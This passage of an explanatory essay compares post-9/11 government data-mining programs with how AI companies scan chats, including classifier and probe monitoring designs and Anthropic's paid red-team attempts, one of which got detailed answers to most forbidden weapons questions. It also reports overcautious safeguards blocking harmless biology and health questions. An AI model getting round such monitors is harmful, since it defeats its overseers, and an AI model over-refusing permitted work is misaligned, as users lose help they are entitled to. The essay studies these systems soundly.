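The council saw more promise in narrower searches. Analysts could look for patterns from past attacks, or work out the steps an attack on a particular target would require. Even a search that caught only repeats of old plots would force terrorists to try methods they had not tested. But the results should only suggest where to investigate further. Nobody should arrest people, search them or deny them their rights solely because of a data-mining result.

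The council thought that human judgement could greatly reduce the number of errors. Reviewers can do this only if they are willing to overrule the software, which makes the council's call for regular audits of a system's operators important.

The council also urged special care with evidence of what people intend, rather than what they are able to do. Buying explosives or taking specialised training shows capability. Investigators infer intent from someone's friends, reading and online searches, and today they could also use the questions that person asks a chatbot. The council did not want to rule out such evidence, but warned that suspecting people because of their associations and intellectual curiosity was a step towards "guilt by association and thought crime".

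### A test in two parts

The National Research Council proposed judging each program by whether it works and whether it is lawful and consistent with society's values. It listed 12 criteria for the first question and 20 for the second.

An agency that wanted to search shop records for people who may be building bombs, for example, would first have to state that purpose precisely and consider whether a cheaper or less intrusive method would work. It would need a scientific reason to think that purchases can distinguish bombers from farmers. It would then test the system in simulations, in a laboratory and in progressively larger field trials, and check whether the system could find the people behind past attacks. Testers would also pose as terrorists without warning the operators. The agency and its contractors could not do all the testing themselves, because both have an interest in the system's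 success. They would also have to report failures.

If the system passed, the agency would then check it against the law and values. The agency would have to show that it needed personal data at all, that it had obtained the data lawfully and that the records were accurate enough for this use. It would explain what happens to someone the system flags, and show that the false-positive rate was acceptable given the purpose of the search, the harm to the people flagged and the likelihood of further investigation. A senior official would certify in writing that the program met the criteria. Because the shops' customers had not agreed to the search, a court or another outside authority would also have to approve it.

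An agency must ask whether its program works even if the program is legal, since an intrusion with no reasonable chance of working is unjustified. Effectiveness alone is not enough either. The council noted that grounding every aircraft would prevent bombings in flight but would also stop millions of innocent people from travelling. It rejected "it's better than doing nothing" as a reason to deploy a program.

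The council gave no figure for an acceptable rate of false positives, so an agency could call any rate acceptable. The requirement therefore constrains an agency only if someone outside the agency can see the rate and challenge it.

The council wanted researchers to use invented data until a system was ready for deployment, because an unproven tool does not justify exposing real people's records. Agencies would then introduce the system at a few sites before expanding its use. The council acknowledged that this meant deploying systems not fully tested on real data. The first small deployment is therefore an experiment on real people, who should have every safeguard from the start.

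### Review, oversight and redress

An agency would have to repeat the evaluation at regular intervals and whenever it changed a program or its purpose. The council's example of such a change was CAPPS II, a planned system for screening airline passengers. In May 2003 the official in charge assured Congress that the system was for aviation security, not law enforcement. By August the government had extended the plan to cover people wanted for violent crimes. The council called this "mission creep". It wanted officials to justify each new use openly, though it did not oppose every one.

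The council also recommended limits on how agencies use information they already hold. American privacy law mostly restricts collection, and the Supreme Court ruled in the 1970s that the Fourth Amendment does not protect records a person has given to a company. An agency can therefore obtain many records easily, and a limit on use may be the main protection left. The council admitted that people who distrust the government would find a limit on use less reassuring than a limit on collection, because officials can more easily break a limit on use. It relied on audits to compensate for this weakness.

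Those audits would include using data-mining software to check the log of users' searches, much as DARPA had planned for TIA. The council thought this might have exposed Robert Hanssen sooner. Hanssen was an FBI agent who used the bureau's computers to spy for Moscow.

Redress matters because a mistaken match can harm the same person repeatedly. In written questions to Harper in 2007, Senator Specter cited a newspaper report about an airline pilot whom officials had stopped dozens of times when he returned from flying overseas, because data mining kept producing his name. The council wanted the government at least to acknowledge when it had harmed an innocent person and to keep it from happening again, for example by correcting the record. Harper went further and wanted people to be able to go to court and see the information used against them.

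One objection to a complaints process is that terrorists could use it to learn whether the system had noticed them. The council answered that a sound program should withstand such attempts. That answer is too hasty, since any reply would help a group test which of its members attract attention. The risk is a reason to limit what the operator reveals about its methods, but an agency can still correct a false record without revealing how it chose whom to flag.

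The council saw "a striking degree of consistency" in what earlier groups had recommended, and did not claim that its own individual proposals were new. It found the failure to act on those earlier recommendations equally striking. It also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programs then used to search databases for terrorists.

### The safeguards in one list

The list below combines the proposals of the Pentagon committee, the 9/11 Commission and the National Research Council with the requirements of the 2007 law. These sources agree on the main points. The council's versions are usually the most exact, and the rules on independent testing and human decisions come mainly from the council. "Operator" means the organisation that runs the system.

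1. The operator states in writing what the system is looking for, what data it may use and what may happen to the people it flags. A new purpose needs a new approval. Otherwise a system built for one danger spreads to others, as CAPPS II began to do.
2. Before full deployment, testers independent of the operator and its suppliers measure how many real cases the system finds and misses, first on realistic invented data and then in a small trial. Otherwise an operator may run a system that has never worked.
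3. The operator measures how many innocent people the system flags and what share of its flags are wrong, and sets limits on both that reflect the harm a flag can do. Otherwise a system that sounds accurate may produce a list made up almost entirely of innocent people.
4. A named senior official approves the system in writing and answers for it. Otherwise nobody is responsible when it causes harm.
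5. A court or another authority outside the operator gives specific approval before the operator searches sensitive data, or data that it gathered secretly, obtained from others without consent or took for a different purpose. Otherwise the searcher alone decides whether its suspicions justify the search.
6. The system uses as little personal data as possible, hides names until there is good reason to reveal them, and deletes what it no longer needs. Otherwise analysts see private details of people who have done nothing wrong, and the stored data invites new uses.
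7. The operator checks that records are accurate and current, and that linked records belong to the same person. Otherwise a clerical error can make a stranger a suspect. In 2003 the Justice Department exempted the FBI's national crime database from a legal duty to keep accurate records.
8. A person examines the evidence, and is free to reject the flag, before anyone takes action that seriously affects the individual. Otherwise a statistical match becomes a verdict.
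9. A log that users cannot alter records who looked at which data and when, and someone regularly checks it for misuse. Otherwise insiders can spy on people undetected. The intelligence office that took over TIA's prototype abandoned its audit trails.
10. Auditors who report independently of the program check at least once a year that the operator is following its rules, and the operator repeats the tests of accuracy whenever the system or its purpose changes. Otherwise the rules may exist only on paper, and old test results may describe a system that no longer exists.
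11. The operator publishes the system's purpose, rules and measured performance as fully as it safely can, and gives the rest to an outside overseer. Otherwise the public cannot judge whether the results justify the intrusion, as with the NSA's report for 2017.
12. A wrongly flagged person can learn of the mistake, contest it and have it corrected, and the operator uses the correction to improve the system. Otherwise the same error can recur indefinitely, as it did for the airline pilot.

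## What the programs that ran produced, 2001–2020

FBI agents were already checking leads from real programs while specialists argued about hypothetical populations. Inspectors general, congressional auditors and an oversight board later examined the results of several of these programs. Most of the programs were not pattern-based searches. The NSA started from telephone numbers it associated with terrorism, and airline screening mainly compared passengers with a list of names. Their record is therefore better evidence of the burden of false leads than of whether a computer can predict who is a terrorist.

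### The tips the NSA sent to the FBI

Stellar Wind, the surveillance program that President Bush authorised in October 2001, covered the content of some international calls and emails and the records of many more. The NSA searched this material and sent the FBI telephone numbers, email addresses and names to investigate. In 2006 the *New York Times* reported, in *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends*, that hundreds of agents had to check thousands of tips a month. Current and former officials told the newspaper that almost all the tips led to dead ends or innocent Americans.

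A typical tip was an American telephone number that had been in contact with a foreign number linked to terrorism. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), FBI agents at first often opened an investigation just to learn whose number it was, because an open investigation let them demand the subscriber's name with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. From October 2003 they carried out a "threat assessment" instead. They looked up the number in FBI, public and commercial databases, and sometimes interviewed the subscriber, but they were not allowed to explain what had led them to that person.

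None of the agents the inspector general's staff interviewed could recall opening an investigation because of one of these assessments. The database searches could still turn up personal details about the subscriber's acquaintances or household members, and field offices generally stored what they learned about the subscriber in FBI databases whether or not they found a link to terrorism.

Some of the false leads came from shared telephones. Agents in Seattle found that people abroad who had no telephone at home were calling relatives in America from local shops that sold prepaid calls. A terrorist might have used the same shop's number, so the NSA could be right about the terrorist and still send the FBI to another customer's relative.

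The FBI's own procedures added to the burden. The NSA rated each phone number and email address to help the bureau set priorities. Only 5% of the leads drawn from call and email records received what was presumably the highest rating (its name is blacked out in the declassified text). Yet headquarters ordered agents to act on about half of all the leads it sent to the Detroit and Seattle offices.

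Nobody could say how many tips were useful, because the FBI did not require field offices to report their results until October 2004. One unit chief said the feedback from field offices amounted to little more than "You're sending us garbage." When the bureau's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, tried to assess the program in early 2004, she had only anecdotes.

In January 2006 the FBI took a random sample of the tips it had received since 2001, and about 30 analysts looked up what had happened to each one. They counted a tip as significant if it led the FBI to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. A tip that only led to an investigation did not count. By this standard, 1.2% of the sampled tips were significant.

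That figure only approximates the precision of the NSA's search, because an informant need not be a terrorist and a deported suspect may not have been one. The method could also have missed some successes. A second analyst reviewed every tip the first had judged significant, but the inspector general described no similar check on the tips the first had dismissed. Because the search started from suspects, its rate of one in 83 was, as expected, much better than the one in 1,000 in the earlier example of screening a whole population, but the tips still overwhelmed the investigators.

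A separate FBI study of email tips from August 2004 to January 2006 found that none had been useful to the bureau's counterterrorism work, according to NWAonline, an Arkansas news site.

The program's supporters judged it very differently. Bush called it a "vital tool", and Vice President Dick Cheney said it had saved "thousands of lives", according to an extract from the *Times* story in beSpacific's *Effectivensss of Domestic Surveillance Program Challenged By Intel Officials*. GantNews reported in 2015 that FBI officials and other intelligence agencies still called the program useful after the 1.2% result. According to a passage quoted on the blog emptywheel, FBI Director Robert Mueller told investigators that an intelligence program's value is very hard to measure without "tagging" the leads it produces. He was right that it is hard, but the FBI could have started tagging leads in 2001.

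Even a tip about a real suspect may give investigators no new information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court required government lawyers to check whether phone numbers in the FBI's applications for surveillance orders had also appeared in Stellar Wind reports. An FBI lawyer told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that, in nearly every case she had seen where a number appeared in both, the FBI already knew the number. Some overlap was to be expected because the numbers came from established FBI investigations, but duplication became a central finding about the phone-records program that followed.

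### A record of nearly every call

In May 2006 the surveillance court began approving the collection of telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), which grew out of a 9/11 Commission proposal, then carried out the most thorough public review of any of these programs.

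The NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst had to start each search from a "seed", a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the seed's contacts, their contacts and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts, the third step would increase the numbers retrieved from about 10,000 to about a million.

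The program was therefore a subject-based search, but it required the government to hold records of almost everybody. The board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the program. It also asked whether the searches had achieved anything that investigators could not have done by requesting particular suspects' records.

It found no threat to the United States in which the program had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 successes for their surveillance programs, 12 of which involved Section 215. The board examined those 12 with access to classified material and sorted them by what the phone records had contributed. Some cases appear in more than one row:

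| Contribution of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
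| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA found it by intercepting emails in which Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, asked an al-Qaeda courier about mixing explosives. FBI agents followed Zazi to New York, and he abandoned the plan when he learned that they were watching him. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI had already connected to the plot. The police arrested Medunjanin months later, so the speed of the phone-records search made no apparent difference.

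Basaaly Moalin of San Diego was the only suspect whom the program arguably uncovered. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his phone number was indirectly linked to a number in Somalia used by the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an investigation of Moalin that it had closed several years earlier for lack of information, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab. The board noted that the four had not planned an attack, and that the FBI might have found Moalin without the program because his number was already linked to other open investigations.

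Even this success looked weaker after a federal appeals court ruling in September 2020. The court found that the bulk collection had been illegal, but upheld the four men's convictions because the wiretap evidence against them had not depended on the program. The judges, who had read the classified record, added that it was inconsistent with any impression officials had given in public that the phone records played a larger part.

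### The case for keeping the program

The agencies argued that catching terrorists was the wrong test, because a search that finds no American contacts for a foreign suspect lets investigators concentrate on more serious threats. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when Stellar Wind began, said the program had helped show that terrorist cells were less embedded in the United States than people had feared, according to the passages on emptywheel.

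The board accepted that such reassurance had some value, especially in an emergency. But it questioned whether the public should accept the collection of everybody's phone records for the sake of help in cases where there was no threat. The value of a reassuring result also depends on how often the search finds real contacts, which nobody had measured. Finding no calls between a suspect and anyone in America means little if the suspect communicates by other means.

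Speed was a stronger argument in principle. The NSA could retrieve three layers of contacts almost instantly, while separate requests to telephone companies might take days or longer and normally revealed only the first layer. The companies had to keep records for only 18 months. The board also described how a second layer could expose a connection that investigators might otherwise miss. If suspect A had called an unremarkable number, B, and B had called a second suspect, C, analysts who saw only A's calls might have no reason to request B's records.

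The board found little evidence that these advantages had produced results. In the four urgent cases, the information reached the FBI quickly but did not help stop an attack.

Officials also argued that the program could have located Khalid al-Mihdhar before the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the NSA listened to his calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was in San Diego. The board replied that the NSA knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked American companies for records of calls to that number alone. The larger failure was that the CIA had not told the FBI about him.

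Some officials compared the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The board answered that the program had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Rachel Brand, one of two dissenters on the five-member board, thought a preventive program should be judged over a longer term and should not have to prove that it had already been the key to stopping an attack. Her objection has some merit, because major plots are so rare that even a useful program might go years without finding one. But the majority had also looked for smaller contributions and found that the records nearly always duplicated what the FBI had learned independently.

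The board had classified briefings, and the agencies had chosen the 12 cases themselves. Agencies often argue that they cannot publish their best successes, which is sometimes true but does little to defend this program. The board wanted "a strong showing of efficacy", not just "some value", to justify collecting the records of nearly every American, and it did not find one.

### The narrower program that replaced it

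In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA now needed the surveillance court's approval for each seed and could obtain only records within two steps of it. In 2018 it still received more than 434 million call records, including duplicates, under orders covering 11 targets.

The oversight board reported in February 2020 that this program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, agents looked into a person and decided no further action was warranted. The other concerned a telephone number already known to the government and led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

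This program produced far fewer reports than the earlier system, which had sent thousands of tips a month. It did not overwhelm investigators with false leads, but each report cost nearly $7 million, and investigators learned very little from them. The two-step limit was less effective at controlling the data itself. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had collected since 2015, because companies had sent it some that it had no authority to receive. It found further problems later that year and shut the program down in early 2019. The board agreed with that decision, and the legal authority for the program expired in March 2020.

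### Passenger scores and the ADVISE tool

The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks, planned systems closer to pattern-based search. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the department's airport security agency, designed CAPPS II to check each airline passenger's identity against commercial databases and assign a risk score. The score would determine whether the passenger received ordinary screening, received extra screening or was referred to the police.

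Congress had listed eight issues that the TSA must resolve before using CAPPS II, including its accuracy, protection against abuse and an appeals process. In February 2004 the GAO found that the agency had fully dealt with only one of them, the creation of an internal oversight board. Homeland Security abandoned the system that summer, after spending more than $100 million, without using it to screen passengers.

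Its replacement, Secure Flight, had the narrower task of comparing passengers' names with the government's watch lists. The TSA took over this job from the airlines and began asking for dates of birth and gender to separate people who shared a name. In 2005 the GAO reported that a contractor had gathered more than 100 million commercial records during testing, although the TSA had told the public it would not store such data. The agency dropped the commercial records, halted development in 2006 to fix security and management problems, and began using Secure Flight in 2009. In 2014 the GAO found that the TSA still had no measure of how often the system matched people wrongly.

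The TSA also added rules for selecting passengers who were not on any watchlist. Under one program, Quiet Skies, air marshals watched some of these passengers during their flights. According to unnamed sources cited by the *Boston Globe* in August 2018, officials told congressional staff that marshals had monitored about 5,000 Americans in the previous few months and that none had merited further scrutiny. This is one of the few public results from a working pattern-based search for dangerous people, and it is what we would expect when so few passengers are dangerous. But a few months of results cannot show whether the rules would ever lead to catching a terrorist.

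In 2003, Homeland Security began developing ADVISE, a general tool for finding links and patterns in large collections of data. It resembled parts of TIA, and its developers repeated one of that program's mistakes by postponing the privacy work. The GAO warned in early 2007 that the department had not assessed the tool's effects on privacy. The department's own privacy office then found that trial projects had used real people's data without the required assessments. Homeland Security ended ADVISE that September, after spending about $42 million, and said that commercial software could do the work more cheaply. The project had not shown how often such a tool would be right, which was the most important question about TIA.

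### Getting off a list

Travellers whom the screening system wrongly stopped could complain to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which Homeland Security opened in 2007. The program could give them a number to enter when booking a flight, so that Secure Flight would stop wrongly matching them to someone on a watch list. This helped people who merely shared a name with a suspect. It did much less for people the government had listed by mistake, because officials would not say whether a person was listed or why.

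A federal judge in Oregon ruled in June 2014 that this process was unconstitutional for people on the No Fly List, who are not allowed to board an aircraft. The government changed the process the following year. It now tells American citizens and permanent residents who complain about being refused boarding whether they are on the list, and sometimes gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons.

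In November 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form, ticked the wrong boxes and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport two months later. She sued in 2006, and the government fought the case for eight years before a judge established what had happened and ordered officials to correct their records. The new procedure would not have told her that she was on the list, because she was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

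## How AI companies scan chats, 2023–2026

AI companies hold the full text of their users' chats, whereas FBI agents who received a telephone number from the NSA usually learned that it had been in contact with another number, but not what anyone had said. The companies search chats mainly for breaches of their own rules, which cover spam and fraud as well as planned attacks.

### From a message to a decision

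The chatbot is the first safeguard, because it can refuse a request. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. OpenAI also trains them to refuse requests that would help someone plan violence.

Separate software checks the conversation. In its statement of April 2026, OpenAI named four kinds of tool:

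- A classifier sorts text or images into categories, such as harassment or violence, and usually gives each a score.
- A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers.
- Hash matching turns a file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of known illegal images.
- A blocklist contains items, such as words or web addresses, that the company has decided in advance to stop.

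OpenAI did not explain how it divides the work among them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives more detail about the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Several can check the same conversation at once, each for a different kind of harm.

Some checks happen while the chatbot is answering. In the safety document for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it scans certain conversations in real time and blocks unsafe answers. Other software looks for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal.

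Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he will make his former boss pay for what she did, and a classifier flags the message. A trained reviewer reads the rest of the conversation and checks the account's activity over time. If the user was asking for help with a claim for unpaid wages, the reviewer dismisses the flag. If he wanted help writing anonymous threats, OpenAI can ban him and close his other accounts. If he has also mentioned buying a gun and waiting outside her house, the reviewer can pass the case on for a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria and may notify the police.

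A company can also warn a user. In its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, a European law that makes online services explain how they moderate content, OpenAI described software that tracks each account's violations and automatically warns users that their accounts may be closed. Human reviewers typically make the findings that can lead to a closure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, such as stopping a user from sharing a particular conversation.

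Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These totals are a poor guide to how many users are dangerous, because they include accounts banned for other breaches, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

### How this differs from Total Information Awareness

An AI company searches records it already holds, in one format and grouped by account, so it does not have TIA's problem of combining records from many organisations. It therefore avoids many of the errors caused by mistaking two people's records for one person's, although several people may share an account.

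The company also has less to infer, because a chatbot user often explains what he wants and why, while TIA's analysts would have had only records of purchases and travel. This is the strongest reason to expect chat scanning to work better than TIA would have. But people also write fiction, exaggerate and lie, so even a plain statement isn't proof, though it is better evidence than a purchase.

Another advantage of chat scanning is that the response to a flag can be milder. TIA was meant to produce leads for investigators, and even a cautious investigation intrudes on an innocent person. An AI company can refuse one answer or send a warning, and most mistaken flags need not lead to anything more serious.

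TIA's search of ordinary transactions never got beyond imaginary people, however, whereas the companies' tools run on real users' private conversations.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's privacy policy said that it used personal data, including what users typed, to prevent illegal activity and misuse. But its early public reports were about organised groups, and readers could have concluded that it was mainly watching for foreign propagandists and professional criminals. The company began publishing reports on malicious use in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

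On 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI published a post that was mostly about users in emotional distress. In one paragraph, OpenAI said that when it detects someone planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversations, may ban the account and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It said it was not then referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

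That October, OpenAI (2025) listed reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among its safeguards. The April 2026 statement covered both the tools and the human decisions. By then the company had described each step from a flag to a referral, but it had not said how many chats pass through any of them.

### Known images of child abuse

Child sexual abuse images are the easiest misuse to detect reliably, because investigators have already identified many of them. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company compares uploads with hashes of images found by its own child safety team or listed by Thorn, an organisation that builds tools against child abuse. A match means someone has already examined the same image and judged it illegal. The software does not have to predict anything about the user, so the rarity of this misuse makes the results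 far less unreliable than it would in a search for terrorists.

New images have no hash on the list, so OpenAI checks them with a classifier made by Thorn. When the classifier flags an image, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a human moderator examines it. If the moderator finds it illegal, the company deletes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that reviews such reports and passes them to the police. US law requires companies to report this material once they know about it, so these reports do not count as referrals.

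OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The total is not a count of offenders. OpenAI said of its 2025 figures that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports.

Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same six months and broke them down by method. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported 613 pieces of content over six months and described using only hash matching. Better detection may therefore explain much of the increase, though use of Claude also grew and the company changed what it counts.

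These tools are unusually hard to test because possessing or creating such images is illegal in the United States. OpenAI pointed out that this prevents companies from using even simulated images to test a model's safeguards. It wants governments to protect companies that do this work responsibly.

### Fraud, hacking and propaganda

A request to translate a friendly message or fix a piece of code looks innocent even when a criminal makes it, so companies detect organised misuse largely by finding many accounts that behave alike. In October 2025, OpenAI described its approach as looking at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

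One of OpenAI's cases was a criminal network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to make its scams more efficient. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another case, in which the company banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to the Chinese government that had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added romance scams and more covert influence operations.

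These cases resemble card fraud more than terrorism because scammers repeat themselves. Once investigators find one account, they can also search for connected accounts. A mistaken ban is a nuisance, and possibly a serious one for someone who uses the service for work, but it does not send police to the user's home.

One company's records show only part of this activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that groups that misuse AI usually combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use more than one company's model. OpenAI may see a batch of polite messages but not the victims who receive them. Combining several companies' records would fill some of the gaps, but it would also recreate the kind of joint database that alarmed people about TIA.

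The published cases are successes that the company selected. Like the 54 successes that the intelligence agencies listed after Snowden's disclosures, they show that the method can find something, but not how many groups it misses or how many innocent users lose their accounts.

### Weapons

People ask about toxins and nuclear physics for study, for work or for a novel. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it can be difficult for a company to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. A topic classifier can avoid this problem by checking whether a conversation contains information that nobody should get from a chatbot and, if it does, blocking the answer regardless of who is asking.

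Anthropic's main system for scanning chats covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes rules about what Claude may discuss, uses a model to generate examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and trains classifiers on those examples. For example, under the rules described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemical weapons.

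The current design works in two stages, much as Senator recommended for counterterrorism. First, a probe checks every exchange by reading patterns in Claude's internal calculations, which takes very little computation. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that uses more computation, combining a probe with a separate classifier to examine both the question and the answer. Because a flag at the first stage leads only to another check, the company can set a low threshold there. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that an earlier two-stage version sent about 10% of traffic to the second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which a probe is followed by a language model that uses more computation.

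Senator's calculation depended on tests that make different mistakes, and he could not show that anyone had built them. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers appear to pick up different signals, and that using both can resist attacks better than using either alone. This is encouraging, but it concerns the attacks that the tests miss and doesn't establish whether they also flag different innocent people.

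People lose out when a safeguard blocks the answer to a harmless question. Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, switches to a less capable model when its safeguards react to a biology question. In August the company announced changes that cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), people asking about their symptoms or lab results should notice the difference. The earlier setting had evidently inconvenienced many people with ordinary health questions.

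### Planned violence

When a company looks for users who may carry out an attack, its reviewers have to judge what a person intends to do. They have no list of known cases to match against, as they do for images, and people also mention violence when they discuss news, history, films and their own fears.

In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that automated systems may pick up signs of danger "without fully capturing intent or nuance". It also said that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. Reading more of a user's chats should help a reviewer recognise that the user is a novelist, or notice that someone's anger is turning into a plan. It also exposes more of an innocent person's private life and gives the reviewer more remarks that could look sinister in hindsight.

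The National Research Council's warning about evidence of intent applies even when a user states his intent directly. An angry person can describe revenge in detail without ever acting on it. A company that sees only the conversation cannot easily learn whether he owns a weapon or has left the house. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

### Clio and the search for unexpected misuse

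Classifiers look for harms that somebody has thought of in advance. Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to find the others. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it turns a large sample of conversations into a map of what people use Claude for:

1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, with instructions to leave out private details.
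2. Software groups conversations on similar topics and discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, again without private information.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still reveals something private.
5. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, and staff browse the result without reading the conversations.

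The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a trial on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. They conceded that it is hard to guarantee mathematically that written summaries protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examined how private information might be extracted from the summaries.

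Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is no longer much of a limit on how many people's conversations a company can analyse.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it removes some of these protections. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In September 2024, this use of Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts all made similar requests. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them. Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

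This comes close to the selective revelation that DARPA wanted for TIA, and shows that a working version is possible. But DARPA intended an outside authority to approve releasing a name, while Anthropic's own staff decide when to examine the individual chats in a group.

The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers were wrongly flagging job seekers who wanted CV advice, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword could do. But the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual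 and violent content.

The comparison is useful for finding mistakes but does not measure an error rate, because the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct. Clio also cannot help much with the rarest dangers, because it finds patterns shared by many conversations. The researchers warned that it would miss a single case of extreme misuse.

### The error rates they publish

The most informative public figures are for Anthropic's weapons classifiers:

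| Classifier | Harmless material wrongly stopped or flagged | Dangerous material caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 2025 | None in a test on invented prompts | 94.8% of weapons prompts in the same test |
| All four weapon types, first version | 0.38% of real queries | About 95% of attacks that would have worked on an unprotected model |
| All four weapon types, 2026 version | 0.05% of real queries | All but one serious weakness closed to testers in 1,700 hours of attempts |

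The nuclear classifier's apparently near-perfect result comes from a small test. Anthropic developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. To protect users' privacy, they tested it on invented prompts, a little over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported that 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct. There were no false positives, so all the errors were missed weapons prompts. The percentages then imply that only about 80 of 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

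The 0.05% figure is much stronger evidence because it comes from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on one month of queries to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model and counted how many it flagged. Anthropic describes the result as the share of harmless queries refused. The count also includes any genuine attempts to learn about weapons, but those are rare enough to ignore. The test that the Princeton blog post proposed for wiretapping software relied on the same assumption. The figure is a rate per query, so a user who sends thousands of queries has a much higher than 0.05% chance of being flagged at least once.

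Anthropic could not measure from real traffic how many dangerous requests its system missed, so it paid people to attack the system. In 198,000 attempts, they found one method that got detailed answers to most of a set of eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight. These figures don't give a miss rate, because most of the attempts were failed steps towards finding a method, and anyone who finds one can use it repeatedly.

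Google's researchers measured false positives separately on several kinds of material, including harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones and a random sample of long real conversations, which they kept out of training and used only for the final test. This matters because a classifier's errors can change in real use. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives an example from email filtering, in which a false-positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750, but an ordinary test would barely show the difference.

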